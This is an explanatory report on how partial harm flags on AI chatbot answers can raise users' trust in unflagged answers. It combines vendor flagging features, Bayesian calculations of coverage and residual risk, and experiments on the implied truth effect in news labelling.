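# How incomplete harm flags can raise trust in unflagged AI answers

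## What a harm flag says, and what its absence may seem to say

A harm flag is a visible mark that a product puts on an AI answer when a check has found the answer likely to be false, dangerous or otherwise harmful. Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten questions about a dispute with a landlord, and two of the answers are flagged. The user can look those two points up elsewhere or ignore them, but still has to decide whether to check the other eight. The missing flag carries some information, unlike in a product without flags, because a check apparently ran and found no problem. How much information it carries depends on which answers the check covers and how often it misses harmful ones, and users can rarely see either.

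The flagger is whatever decides which answers get a flag: a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), a second language model that reads the first one's answer, or a person. Many automatic flaggers run what developers call a groundedness check, which tests whether a set of reference documents supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. In Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a guide for developers, a customer asks a support chatbot for the current interest rate. The chatbot answers 5%, but the reference document gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The tool detects the mismatch and changes the answer to 4.5%, but leaves out the date. If the rate has changed since July 2024, the customer now has a wrong figure that would pass the check because it matches the document.

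### Flags in current products

Some products mark the whole answer. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a warning mode in NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding checks to chatbots. The mode looks for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. It gets extra responses from the model to the same question (two by default), then has the model judge whether they agree with the original. If they don't, the user sees a warning, by default "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." Unique's *AI Answer Assessment* describes a feature that shows a green, yellow or red verdict at the foot of the answer. Green is a pass mark, a visible sign that a check ran and found no problem. The page also includes a small coverage disclosure, meaning a statement to users of what a flagger checks and how much it misses. It states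 that the feature looks at hallucination and not at every aspect of quality, but gives no figure for misses.

Other products mark passages inside the answer. Contextual AI's *Groundedness scoring of model responses now Generally Available* announced an interface that visibly distinguishes unsupported claims from supported ones. Slack's workplace assistant, Slackbot, has a more limited feature. When Slackbot links to a nonexistent file or names a nonexistent person or channel, Slack replaces the reference with a tag such as "Link not found". Slack lists no other inventions as detectable, and no tag appears if Slackbot gets the date of a deadline wrong. Slack tells users to verify everything, but it also tells them to review the full response carefully if they see a tag, and a reader could easily take that to mean that an untagged response needs less care.

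Google's Gemini had a more elaborate scheme called double-check. As Google explained it in May 2024, the user pressed a button under an answer and Google Search looked for web content to compare with the answer's statements. Green meant that the search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found differing content or nothing relevant. Text stayed uncoloured if the search had too little information to evaluate it or if it was not meant as fact, and the feature skipped some content, such as code and tables. A lack of colour therefore never meant that a statement had passed the check. But according to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, which presents the feature as a design example, the explanation of the colours was in a pop-up that opened only when the user clicked "Understand the results". Anyone who didn't click had to guess, and it would be natural to guess that uncoloured text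 next to orange text had nothing wrong with it. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their actual users.

Google may have since dropped the feature. Its help index still listed double-checking in May 2026, but by October its page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* covered only links to sources.

Flags can also mark danger or abuse rather than falsehood. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan ChatGPT's prompts, answers and uploads. When they find a problem, ChatGPT typically warns the user that the content may violate a policy, or blocks the response. Salesforce's *Create responsible generative AI* gives the example of software that flags toxic language in a drafted reply and asks the customer service agent to review it before sending. The agent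 sees any flag, but the customer bears the consequences of the reply, even when the agent sent it because no flag appeared.

A harm flag is different from a label that only identifies a picture or text as AI-generated. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels meant to stop it from misleading people, and a harm flag is the second kind. The paper urges designers of both kinds of label to consider what viewers will infer about unlabeled content.

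### Three ways an answer can stay unflagged

An unflagged answer is any answer the product shows without a harm flag. The flagger may have checked it and correctly passed it, as the user hopes.

The flagger may instead have checked the answer and missed the problem. NVIDIA's method, for example, compares repeated responses, so it gives no warning when a model makes the same mistake every time. Microsoft's tool accepts text in any language but is optimised for English, so it still gives a verdict on a Portuguese answer, though that verdict deserves less weight.

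An answer may also have no flag because the flagger never checked it. In NVIDIA's library, the developer has to turn the check on for chosen kinds of question. The documentation's example turns it on for questions about people, and a chatbot set up that way would show an answer about medicines without a warning because nothing had checked it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* likewise describes extra checks that run only on some requests in those two fields. Even a checked answer has been checked only for particular problems. Slack, for example, checks Slackbot's answers for dead links but does not check their dates.

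Software can make these cases hard to tell apart before any user sees the answer. In OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, a check that developers can build into their products, the checking model sometimes returns garbled output. The tool then reports "flagged=false", with a confidence of zero and an error message in a separate field. A developer who reads only the first field will think the answer passed when the check actually broke down. NVIDIA's fact-checking tool does the opposite. If the checking model hits its output limit before it reaches a verdict, the tool scores the answer as inaccurate and blocks it.

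For each sentence in an AI answer, the service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* reports whether a check was necessary and which documents, if any, support the sentence. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means that the model looks up documents and writes its answer from them.) "Here is what I found" needs no check, so it gets no citation. The false claim that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet is checked and fails, so it also gets no citation. A product that displayed only the citations would hide the difference between a sentence that needed no check and one that failed, even though the service's data records it.

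### The same problem in numbers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The flagger catches 60 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Coverage, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of harmful answers that the flagger flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false flag rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The two usually rise and fall together. OpenAI's tool, for instance, flags a claim when its confidence that the claim has a problem passes a threshold. OpenAI advises developers to start at 0.7, then lower the threshold to catch subtler errors or raise it to avoid borderline flags.

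Residual risk is the share of unflagged answers that are harmful, here 40 of 895, or 4.5%. It is easy to confuse with the share of harmful answers that the flagger misses, which is 40%. Residual risk is lower because most of the chatbot's answers were harmless, so it would rise on riskier material. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were harmful and the flagger's error rates stayed the same, it would miss 120 of them and leave 785 answers unflagged in total, for a residual risk of about 15%.

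If errors are independent, a residual risk of 4.5% per answer gives the user with eight unflagged answers roughly a 31% chance that at least one is harmful. Without a flagger, and with a 10% risk per answer, that chance would be 57%. The flagger has helped a good deal, but there is still a decent case for checking any answer the user means to act on.

The checked share is the share of all answers that the flagger examines. If the flagger examines all 1,000, the checked share is 100%, and it examined and passed all 40 missed answers. But the same table could come from a flagger that examines a random 750 answers, 75 of them harmful, and catches 60 of the harmful ones. It would then have examined and missed 15 harmful answers, and the other 25 would be among the 250 answers it never examined. Residual risk is still 4.5% overall, but it is 2.3% (15 of 645) among the unflagged answers that the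 flagger examined and 10% among the ones it never examined, the same as with no flagger. A user who can't tell the two groups apart can only rely on the 4.5% average.

Warranted trust is how confident someone should be in an unflagged answer, given the flagger's real coverage and false flag rate. In the example, it is 95.5%, up from 90% with no flagger. Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation. Excess trust is any confidence above the warranted level. Someone who treats the eight unflagged answers as certain has 4.5 percentage points of excess trust.

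### The implied truth effect and its neighbours

The implied truth effect occurs when people believe or use unflagged items more because other items carry flags. The warning effect occurs when people believe or use an item less because it carries a flag itself. An implied truth effect need not be a mistake. In the example, the absence of a flag justifies a rise in belief from 90% to 95.5%, but not a larger one.

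Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) were the first to state and name the idea, in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first test, in July and August 2017, 5,271 Americans rated untagged news headlines as somewhat more accurate when some of the other headlines carried a "disputed" tag.

*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacious passages in web texts. One participant in the paper's user study remarked that people might assume the text without highlights was fine. This single remark doesn't show how many users think this way, and it was about bad arguments rather than false statements.

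People sometimes confuse the implied truth effect with backfire, in which a warning raises belief in the item that carries it. Pennycook and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq strengthened the false belief among strong conservatives, and note that later studies failed to find similar effects. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports something like backfire for AI. Some participants took a disclaimer on AI-generated information as a sign of honesty, and one said that it made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more believable. These individual comments don't establish that disclaimers raise trust on average. On the study's rating scale, AI disclaimers had about the same influence as disclaimers on financial or medical information. The comments also concern belief in the answer that carries the disclaimer, whereas the implied truth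 effect concerns answers without one.

The illusory truth effect has a similar name to the implied truth effect, but its cause is repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, so a chatbot that repeated a false claim across several answers could make people believe it more, even in a product with no flags. An experiment can separate the two effects by showing two groups the same items equally often and flagging some items for only one group. Any effect of repetition is then the same in both groups, so the difference between them comes from the flags.

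Warnings can also breed general distrust, which would lower trust in unflagged answers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users. Compared with no label, a label that disclosed the sycophancy lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust in it by 0.18. These shifts are small, and the labels had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. The labels described the whole system, so there were no unflagged answers to compare with flagged ones. Flags on single answers might still cause similar distrust. A user who sees two flags in ten answers may decide that the chatbot is unreliable and check the other eight, while another user may assume those eight have been cleared. If both reactions are common, average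 belief in unflagged answers could stay the same in an experiment even though the flags had changed many people's minds.

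## How much more trust an unflagged answer deserves

A rational user should trust an unflagged answer a little more than one from a product without flags. To see how much more, let p be the probability that an answer is harmless before anyone looks for a flag, c the probability that the flagger examines it, and e the probability that the flagger misjudges an answer it examines.

A harmless answer gets a flag only if the flagger examines it and errs, which has probability ce, so it stays unflagged with probability 1 − ce. A harmful answer gets a flag if the flagger examines it and judges it correctly, which has probability c(1 − e), so it stays unflagged with probability 1 − c(1 − e). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unflagged answer is harmless is

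p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

This is higher than p if harmless answers are more likely than harmful ones to stay unflagged, that is, if 1 − ce is greater than 1 − c(1 − e). As long as the flagger examines some answers, that simplifies to e being less than one half. (If p is already 0 or 1, no evidence can change it.) A missing flag carries no information if the flagger errs half the time, and is evidence that the answer is harmful if it errs more often than that.

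Pennycook and colleagues built their model of news labels from the same elements, namely a reader's prior belief in a headline, the chance that fact-checkers looked at it, and the chance that they got it wrong. They report that belief in unlabelled headlines rises whatever values the reader assigns to these. Taken literally, that can't be right for a reader who thinks fact-checkers are wrong more often than not, so the model presumably includes an assumption that they are right more than half the time. In an earlier abstract, Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect the necessary consequence of Bayesian updating, but in the published abstract they say only that updating can lead to it. The stronger wording is correct for an ideal reasoner who meets the conditions above, though real people may not reason this way.

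The size of the rise depends heavily on c. With a prior of 90% and a checker that never errs, belief in an unflagged item should rise to only 90.9% if the checker examines one item in ten, but to 98.9% if it examines nine in ten. Human fact-checkers check a small fraction of the news, whereas an automatic flagger can examine every answer a chatbot gives, so a missing flag on an AI answer may deserve much more weight than a missing label on a headline.

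### The running example

Most classifiers miss harmful answers far more often than they flag harmless ones, so a single error rate is too crude. Coverage and the false flag rate, both counted over all answers, examined or not, are easier to work with. A harmless answer stays unflagged with probability one minus the false flag rate, and a harmful answer with probability one minus coverage. In the example of 1,000 answers, those probabilities are 95% and 40%, so a harmless answer is 2.375 times as likely as a harmful one to stay unflagged. Before flagging, the odds that an answer is harmless are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.375 gives odds of about 21.4 to 1 for an unflagged answer, so the warranted level of trust is about 95.5%.

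A flag is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. A harmful answer is twelve times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged (60% against 5%), so belief in a flagged answer should fall from 90% to 43%. Belief drops by 47 percentage points for each of the 105 flagged answers and rises by 5.5 points for each of the 895 unflagged ones. The total drop and the total rise are equal apart from rounding, because flagging doesn't change how many answers are harmful. A user who lowers their belief in flagged answers must therefore raise their belief in unflagged ones above 90% to be consistent, so some implied truth effect follows from taking the flags seriously.

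The rise in trust can still do harm. Users can't tell the 40 missed harmful answers from the 855 good ones, so their belief in both rises by 5.5 points. Below a level called break-even coverage, the added belief in missed harmful answers outweighs the lost belief in flagged ones.

### Where excess trust comes from

Suppose a user thinks the flagger catches 95 of the 100 harmful answers. The user will expect 5 harmful answers among 860 unflagged ones, a residual risk of 0.6%. The true figure is 4.5%, nearly eight times as high. The user has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about how many harmful answers the flagger catches.

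The table gives the result for other beliefs, assuming the user is right about everything else. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the eight unflagged answers in the landlord dispute is harmful, if errors are independent.

| Coverage the user assumes | Residual risk the user infers | Trust in an unflagged answer | Excess trust (points) | Inferred chance of a harmful answer among eight |
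|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 90.0% | −5.5 | 57% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 92.4% | −3.1 | 47% |
| 60% (true) | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 97.7% | +2.2 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99.4% | +3.9 | 5% |

At 5% assumed coverage, the flagger would flag harmful and harmless answers equally often, so the absence of a flag would give the user no information. Excess trust can never exceed the residual risk, here 4.5 points. Even a few points can matter, because people act on risks rather than on percentage points of trust. Someone who puts the chance of at least one bad answer among eight at 5% may reasonably skip checking, but someone who puts it at 31% probably shouldn't.

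A user can also be wrong about the prior. If 30% of the answers are harmful and the user believes it is 10%, the user will trust unflagged answers at 95.5% when 84.7% is warranted. This excess trust comes from the user's mistaken prior, and in this example the flags reduce it from 20 percentage points to 11.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people's beliefs about a test's reliability affect how they interpret a negative result. *Experience and confidence in health technologies* followed families in western Kenya who used rapid malaria tests. Among those who tested negative, 61% had said before the test that malaria was very likely, and 14% still said so afterwards. People who had more confidence in negative results were more likely to revise their belief downwards. However, a negative malaria test is an explicit result given to the patient, so it is more like a mark showing that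 an AI answer passed a check than a missing flag, which a user may not notice.

Medical ethicists call the same error false reassurance. *Sense and sensitivity*, on mass testing in the pandemic, treats it as the most significant moral problem with false negatives, since a person who gets one may unwittingly spread the virus. How often it happens depends partly on what people are told about the test and on what a negative result allows them to do. The paper therefore argues strongly against using negatives from a test with low sensitivity to exempt people from restrictions. A company grants the same kind of exemption when it lets staff send unflagged AI drafts to customers without reading them.

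### Why pass marks remove the inference in the model

If every passed answer carries a pass mark, an answer with no mark has not been examined. Suppose harmless and harmful answers are equally likely to be examined. Then unmarked harmless answers make up a fraction p(1 − c) of all answers, and unmarked harmful ones make up (1 − p)(1 − c). The factor 1 − c cancels, so a reader's belief that an unmarked answer is harmless should return to p. Pennycook and colleagues get the same result in their model, where pass marks reduce the implied truth effect to zero.

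In their second experiment, each participant saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and learned that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. In one group, the researchers stamped 12 of the 16 false headlines "FALSE". That left 4 false and 16 true headlines unstamped, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, up from 50%. In another group, they also stamped 12 of the true headlines "TRUE", which left 4 false and 4 true headlines unstamped and returned the chance to 50%. A participant who knew the mix of true and false headlines would therefore have been justified in showing a large implied truth effect in the first group and none in the second.

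The argument for pass marks helps less with AI answers than it seems to. If the flagger examines only a random 750 of the 1,000 answers, pass marks help users tell the examined answers from the riskier unexamined ones. But the 15 harmful answers that the flagger examined and missed now carry a pass mark too. If the flagger examines all 1,000 answers, all 895 unflagged answers get a pass mark, their residual risk is still 4.5%, and the mark gives users the same information as the missing flag did. The model's case for pass marks therefore depends on some answers going unexamined. It doesn't address harmful answers that the flagger examines and misses, so whether pass marks suit classifiers remains an open question.

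The cancellation also fails when the flagger doesn't choose which answers to examine at random. Developers often have good reason to examine suspicious answers first. Suppose the flagger examines 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 360 of the 900 harmless ones. The unmarked answers are then 10 harmful and 540 harmless, a residual risk of 1.8%. An unmarked answer deserves 98.2% trust, well above the 90% prior, because the flagger didn't find it suspicious enough to examine. The implied truth effect therefore persists despite the pass marks, and it is justified in this case.

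A flagger can also examine harmless answers more often than harmful ones. A groundedness check, for example, needs reference documents, and a chatbot may be more likely to invent things when it has none. If such a flagger examines 720 of the harmless answers but only 40 of the harmful ones, it leaves 180 harmless and 60 harmful answers unmarked. Only 75% of the unmarked answers are then harmless, so a user who went back to the prior of 90% would be 15 percentage points too trusting. A developer who relies on pass marks therefore needs to know how the flagger selects answers as well as how many it examines.

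### When average coverage misleads

So far we have treated coverage as a single number. But a flagger may detect one kind of harm very well and miss nearly all of another, so a user who knows its average coverage exactly can still badly misjudge a particular unflagged answer.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers are about current rates, fees and legal deadlines, and any harm in them comes from outdated information. In the other 800, any harm comes from invented facts. The flagger compares answers with stored documents, so it catches nearly all the invented facts. It catches almost none of the outdated answers, because the documents are outdated too.

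| | Rates and deadlines | Everything else | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Harmful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Coverage | 7.5% | 95% | 60% |
| Harmless but flagged | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| Unflagged | 189 | 706 | 895 |
| Harmful and unflagged | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Residual risk | 19.6% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

The totals match the running example, and average warranted trust is still 95.5%. But a tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give, and sees no flag, should trust the answer at about 80%, almost exactly what it would deserve without a flagger. A tenant who applies the average has 15 points of excess trust, far more than the user had who misjudged overall coverage by 35 points. On all the other questions, the average is about 4 points too low.

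Experience with the product would probably make this worse. Of the 60 correct flags, 57 are on inventions, so a user who follows them up will learn that the flagger is good at spotting inventions. The user won't learn how poorly it spots outdated answers, because the ones it misses have no flag to prompt a check. These numbers are made up, but the effect requires only a flagger that catches some kinds of error better than others.

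Pennycook and colleagues raise a version of this worry about news. Fact-checkers mostly label blatant fabrications, and the researchers suggest that these labels may make subtler material more believable, such as heavily slanted accounts of real events or conspiracy theories that link true events. They did not test this. The false headlines in their first experiment, for instance, all came from wholly fabricated stories, so the suggestion is still an inference from the model and from the effect they found among fabrications.

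Coverage can also vary with time. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email, according to which Facebook took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. During that time, coverage of the story was zero. An automatic flagger is much faster, but a chatbot that displays its answer before the check finishes still leaves a short gap.

### People often infer too little from silence

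All of this depends on users noticing a missing flag and drawing a conclusion from it. There is a fair amount of experimental evidence that people are bad at this, which would make the implied truth effect smaller than the formula predicts.

Economists have studied silence mainly when studying disclosure. In theory, a seller with a good product will say so. Buyers then infer that silent sellers have something less good, so the best of the remaining sellers speak up too. This continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst product. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers, who had to guess it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless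 they got repeated feedback.

If users of AI products behaved like the receivers in the game, they could make two errors with opposite effects on trust. A missing flag is good news, so users who read too little into it would trust unflagged answers too little. A company's failure to publish a figure for its flagger's coverage may be bad news, since a company with an impressive figure would have a reason to advertise it. Users who read too little into that silence would overestimate the flagger's coverage and trust unflagged answers too much. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not involve AI products.

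*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studies why people neglect missing information. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess. They knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before starting. In one task, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while the computer hid a 50 and a 90. Allowing for two hidden numbers below 100 would give an answer of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers would give 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a stand-in value for each hidden number.

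The participants behind that median were split, with the typical behaviour of 60% matching either correct reasoning or complete neglect of the hidden numbers. Many apparently never thought of the hidden numbers, since a simple on-screen reminder cut neglect by about half, while harder arithmetic increased it. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't help, unlike the repeated feedback in the disclosure game. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong neglect of selection in a game where people decided on investments after learning from other people's outcomes.

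If chatbot users split in a similar way, their average trust would be misleading. Suppose half of them ignore missing flags and stay at 90%, while the other half assume 95% coverage and trust unflagged answers at 99.4%. Average trust is then 94.7%, slightly below the warranted 95.5%, even though half the users trust the answers too much. The analogy is loose, because Enke hid the numbers themselves, whereas a chatbot user sees the whole answer and lacks only the flag. A flag on a neighbouring answer may also remind the user that a check exists.

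Even trained people interpret negative results inconsistently. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found only one study devoted to negative test results, in which 56% of participants thought disease was more likely after the negative result than before. Of the studies that covered both positive and negative results, one found correct estimates for negatives and three found poor ones.

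People can also read too much into evidence when it is weak. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) had 500 people judge which of two decks a single card came from. Participants made too much of the evidence when a card pointed to the right deck less than about 60% of the time (multiplying the odds by less than about 1.5), and too little when the evidence was stronger. They reacted to very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

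In the running example, a missing flag multiplies the odds by 2.375, so if this pattern holds, users would be expected to give it too little weight. With the same false flag rate, the multiplier drops below 1.5 once coverage is under about 37%, so users might give too much weight to a missing flag from a poor flagger. The card experiments can't settle this, because participants had to look at the card, and the paper acknowledges that people may ignore very weak information.

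The overreaction would also be modest. At 20% coverage, warranted trust is 91.4%. A user who treated the evidence as twice as strong as it is (squaring the multiplier) would reach 92.7%, which is 1.3 points too high. Wrongly believing the same flagger had 95% coverage would bring a user to 99.4%, which is 8 points too high.

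## How readers respond when only some false news is labelled

Researchers have tested the implied truth effect most directly on news. They compare unlabelled headlines in a feed where some false headlines carry labels with the same headlines in a feed without labels. Headlines differ from AI answers in the share that anyone checks, and also in their source, since headlines come from many publishers while a chatbot's answers all come from one system.

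### A small rise in belief

In the first of their two studies, Pennycook and colleagues showed each participant 24 headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Twelve were true and came from mainstream outlets, and twelve were invented. One group saw the headlines without labels. For the other group, the researchers put "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines, with the six varying by participant. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

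The label lowered the ratings of false headlines that carried it by 0.032. Headlines without a label were rated 0.011 higher than the same headlines in the group that saw no labels (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). False headlines had an average rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no labels, 0.187 when they carried a label, and 0.229 when only other headlines did. Ratings of unlabelled true headlines rose by about as much, from 0.530 to 0.542. The label lowered ratings about twice as much for headlines that suited a participant's politics, but the increase for unlabelled headlines was about the same either way.

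A gain of 0.011 is very small, equivalent to about one rating in thirty moving up a single step, say from "not very accurate" to "somewhat accurate". One reason may be that many participants didn't notice the label or didn't know what it meant, as their written comments suggest. The order of the headlines also diluted the effect a little. With six labels scattered at random, on average one in seven of the unlabelled headlines comes before the first label, and the analysis counted those ratings too. If the effect starts only when a reader has seen a label, its size was nearer 0.013.

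The researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant. Of these, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked the headline and verified it, and another 28.3% gave neither that answer nor the answer that nobody had checked it yet. If the whole gain came from the 21.5%, their ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by about 0.05, which is more than the label lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it. The averages can't confirm this, but the possibility is a reason not to dismiss a small average effect in an AI product, where a minority of users may be making most of the mistakes.

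### A larger rise in sharing, and the effect of "TRUE" stamps

Pennycook and colleagues ran their second study, which used "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps, in February 2019. The "FALSE" stamp, a single word in red across the picture, was much blunter than the "Disputed" label. All 1,568 participants had said they would be willing to share political content on social media, and they were asked whether they would consider sharing each headline on Facebook. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the 16 false headlines, and the last group also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the 16 true headlines.

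| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

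(The last two rows are weighted averages of the rows above them.)

The "FALSE" stamp cut willingness to share the headlines that carried it by nearly half, but willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. True headlines gained less, which suggests that readers did not use the missing stamp only to support what was already plausible. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak, though (p = 0.038).

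Participants had been told unusually clearly that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and that a headline without a stamp was either unchecked or checked and found true. The effect still appeared, and 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. That figure may overstate the confusion, because the only ready-made answers were "unchecked" and "verified". Participants who understood that it could be either had to write that in, and 6.3% did. Some rise was also justified, since most of the unstamped headlines in this group were true. Even so, a line in a company's help pages saying "we don't check everything" probably wouldn't remove the effect, since these participants had read a more precise explanation minutes before they answered.

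Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the increase in willingness to share unstamped headlines. The proportion of people who took a missing stamp to mean "verified" fell to 16.0%, and willingness to share unstamped headlines fell below its level in the group without stamps, to 26.9% for false headlines and 35.2% for true ones. The formal model predicts only a return to that level. Pennycook and colleagues take the further drop as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Readers with a dozen verified headlines to choose from may also have little reason to risk sharing an unverified one. Although people became less willing to share unchecked true headlines, the trade-off still looks good across all headlines, since adding "TRUE" stamps reduced the sharing of false news by a further four percentage points and the sharing of true news by about one.

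An AI product couldn't count on the same trade-off, because the "TRUE" stamp in this experiment appeared only on true headlines, whereas an automatic flagger would put pass marks on some harmful answers. The stamp raised willingness to share true headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%, and there is no obvious reason why a mistaken pass mark would have a smaller effect on a harmful answer.

### Experiments that found no clear effect

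Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, ran a similar experiment in May 2017, two months before Pennycook and colleagues began theirs. Their 2,994 participants, from the same online marketplace, rated three true and six false headlines, except for a control group that rated the bare claims instead. In some groups, four of the six false headlines carried a label that read either "Disputed" or "Rated false", followed by "by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". The labels reduced the share of participants who accepted a false headline as accurate from 29% to 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false".

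Belief in unlabelled false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the other labels read "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they read "Rated false". Neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero, and Clayton and colleagues state in their abstract that the labels did not affect belief in unlabelled headlines. But they also point out that their results are close to the other team's estimate, since 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals about 0.034 on the four-point scale. They add that their study lacked the precision to detect an effect of that size. With their standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, a true effect of 0.034 would have reached significance only about one time in eight, so a null result was likely even if the effect exists.

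*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports that correcting some false posts did not significantly change people's belief in uncorrected ones, or their willingness to share them. In a March 2021 survey, 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom each saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, a short comment from another user debunked four of the false posts. In one of these groups, the comment also linked to a news organisation's fact-check. Belief in the other two false posts rose by an estimated 0.04 points with plain comments and fell by 0.06 with links, but neither change was significant.

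All three experiments used four-point accuracy ratings, so their results can go on one scale:

| Experiment | False items labelled | Change for labelled items | Change for unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, "Disputed" | 6 of 12 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" | 4 of 6 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" | 4 of 6 | −0.34 | +0.04 |
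| Altay and colleagues, comment | 4 of 6 | −0.01 to −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Altay and colleagues, comment with link | 4 of 6 | −0.07 to −0.16 | −0.06 |

(The last column covers false items only, except in the first row, which pools true and false. The ranges run across the three countries.)

An average of the last column, weighted towards the more precise estimates, is about 0.03. This is rough because it treats a stranger's comment and a fact-checker's label as the same thing, and because Pennycook and colleagues' results get about four-fifths of the weight. The other experiments therefore don't confirm the effect, but only the result for comments with links is evidence against it. Judging by the reported p-value, the 95% interval for that estimate ends at about 0.02, below 0.034.

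User comments were unlikely to cause much spillover, because readers don't expect other users to check every post. The comments also had little effect on the posts they debunked, so any spillover would be too small to detect. An automatic flagger, by contrast, examines every answer, so this null result is weak evidence about AI products.

### Warnings that lower belief in true news

A warning can also make people doubt everything around it, which would hide or cancel an implied truth effect. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, about half the participants who saw headlines first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. Clayton and colleagues suggest a link to the "tainted truth" effect, in which eyewitnesses who are warned about misinformation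 overcorrect and recognise fewer true details. The closest chatbot equivalent is the standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. Because that notice concerns a single source, it might reduce belief in harmless answers more than a warning about social media in general would, but the experiment didn't test such a notice.

The effect of the labels also depended on the general warning. "Rated false" labels on false headlines raised belief in the true ones by only 0.03 among participants who had not read the warning, but by 0.17 among those who had, enough to offset the drop in belief the warning caused. This is one of several interactions in the analysis and may be due to chance. But it makes sense that a missing label reassures people more when something has just made them suspicious, and many chatbots with harm flags also display a standing notice.

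Labels on the wrong items do more direct harm. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, in which readers relied on warning labels to decide which news to trust, even when the labels were mistaken. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, cites work by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously placed misinformation labels reduced the credibility of authentic content.

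The literature review in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes an experiment in which three interventions reduced belief in misinformation but made participants more suspicious of authentic information.

In the running example, 45 of the chatbot's 105 flags are on harmless answers, and users who behaved like these readers would trust all 45 answers less. Horne and Nevo's explanation is that people have learned to follow labels because most of those they have seen were placed by humans and were usually right, and they still follow them where errors are more common. If that is correct, the same habit could lead users to trust unflagged answers too much, because they would assume an automatic flagger is as accurate as a fact-checker. The experiments tested misplaced labels but not missing ones, so this remains a guess.

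### Why the results differ

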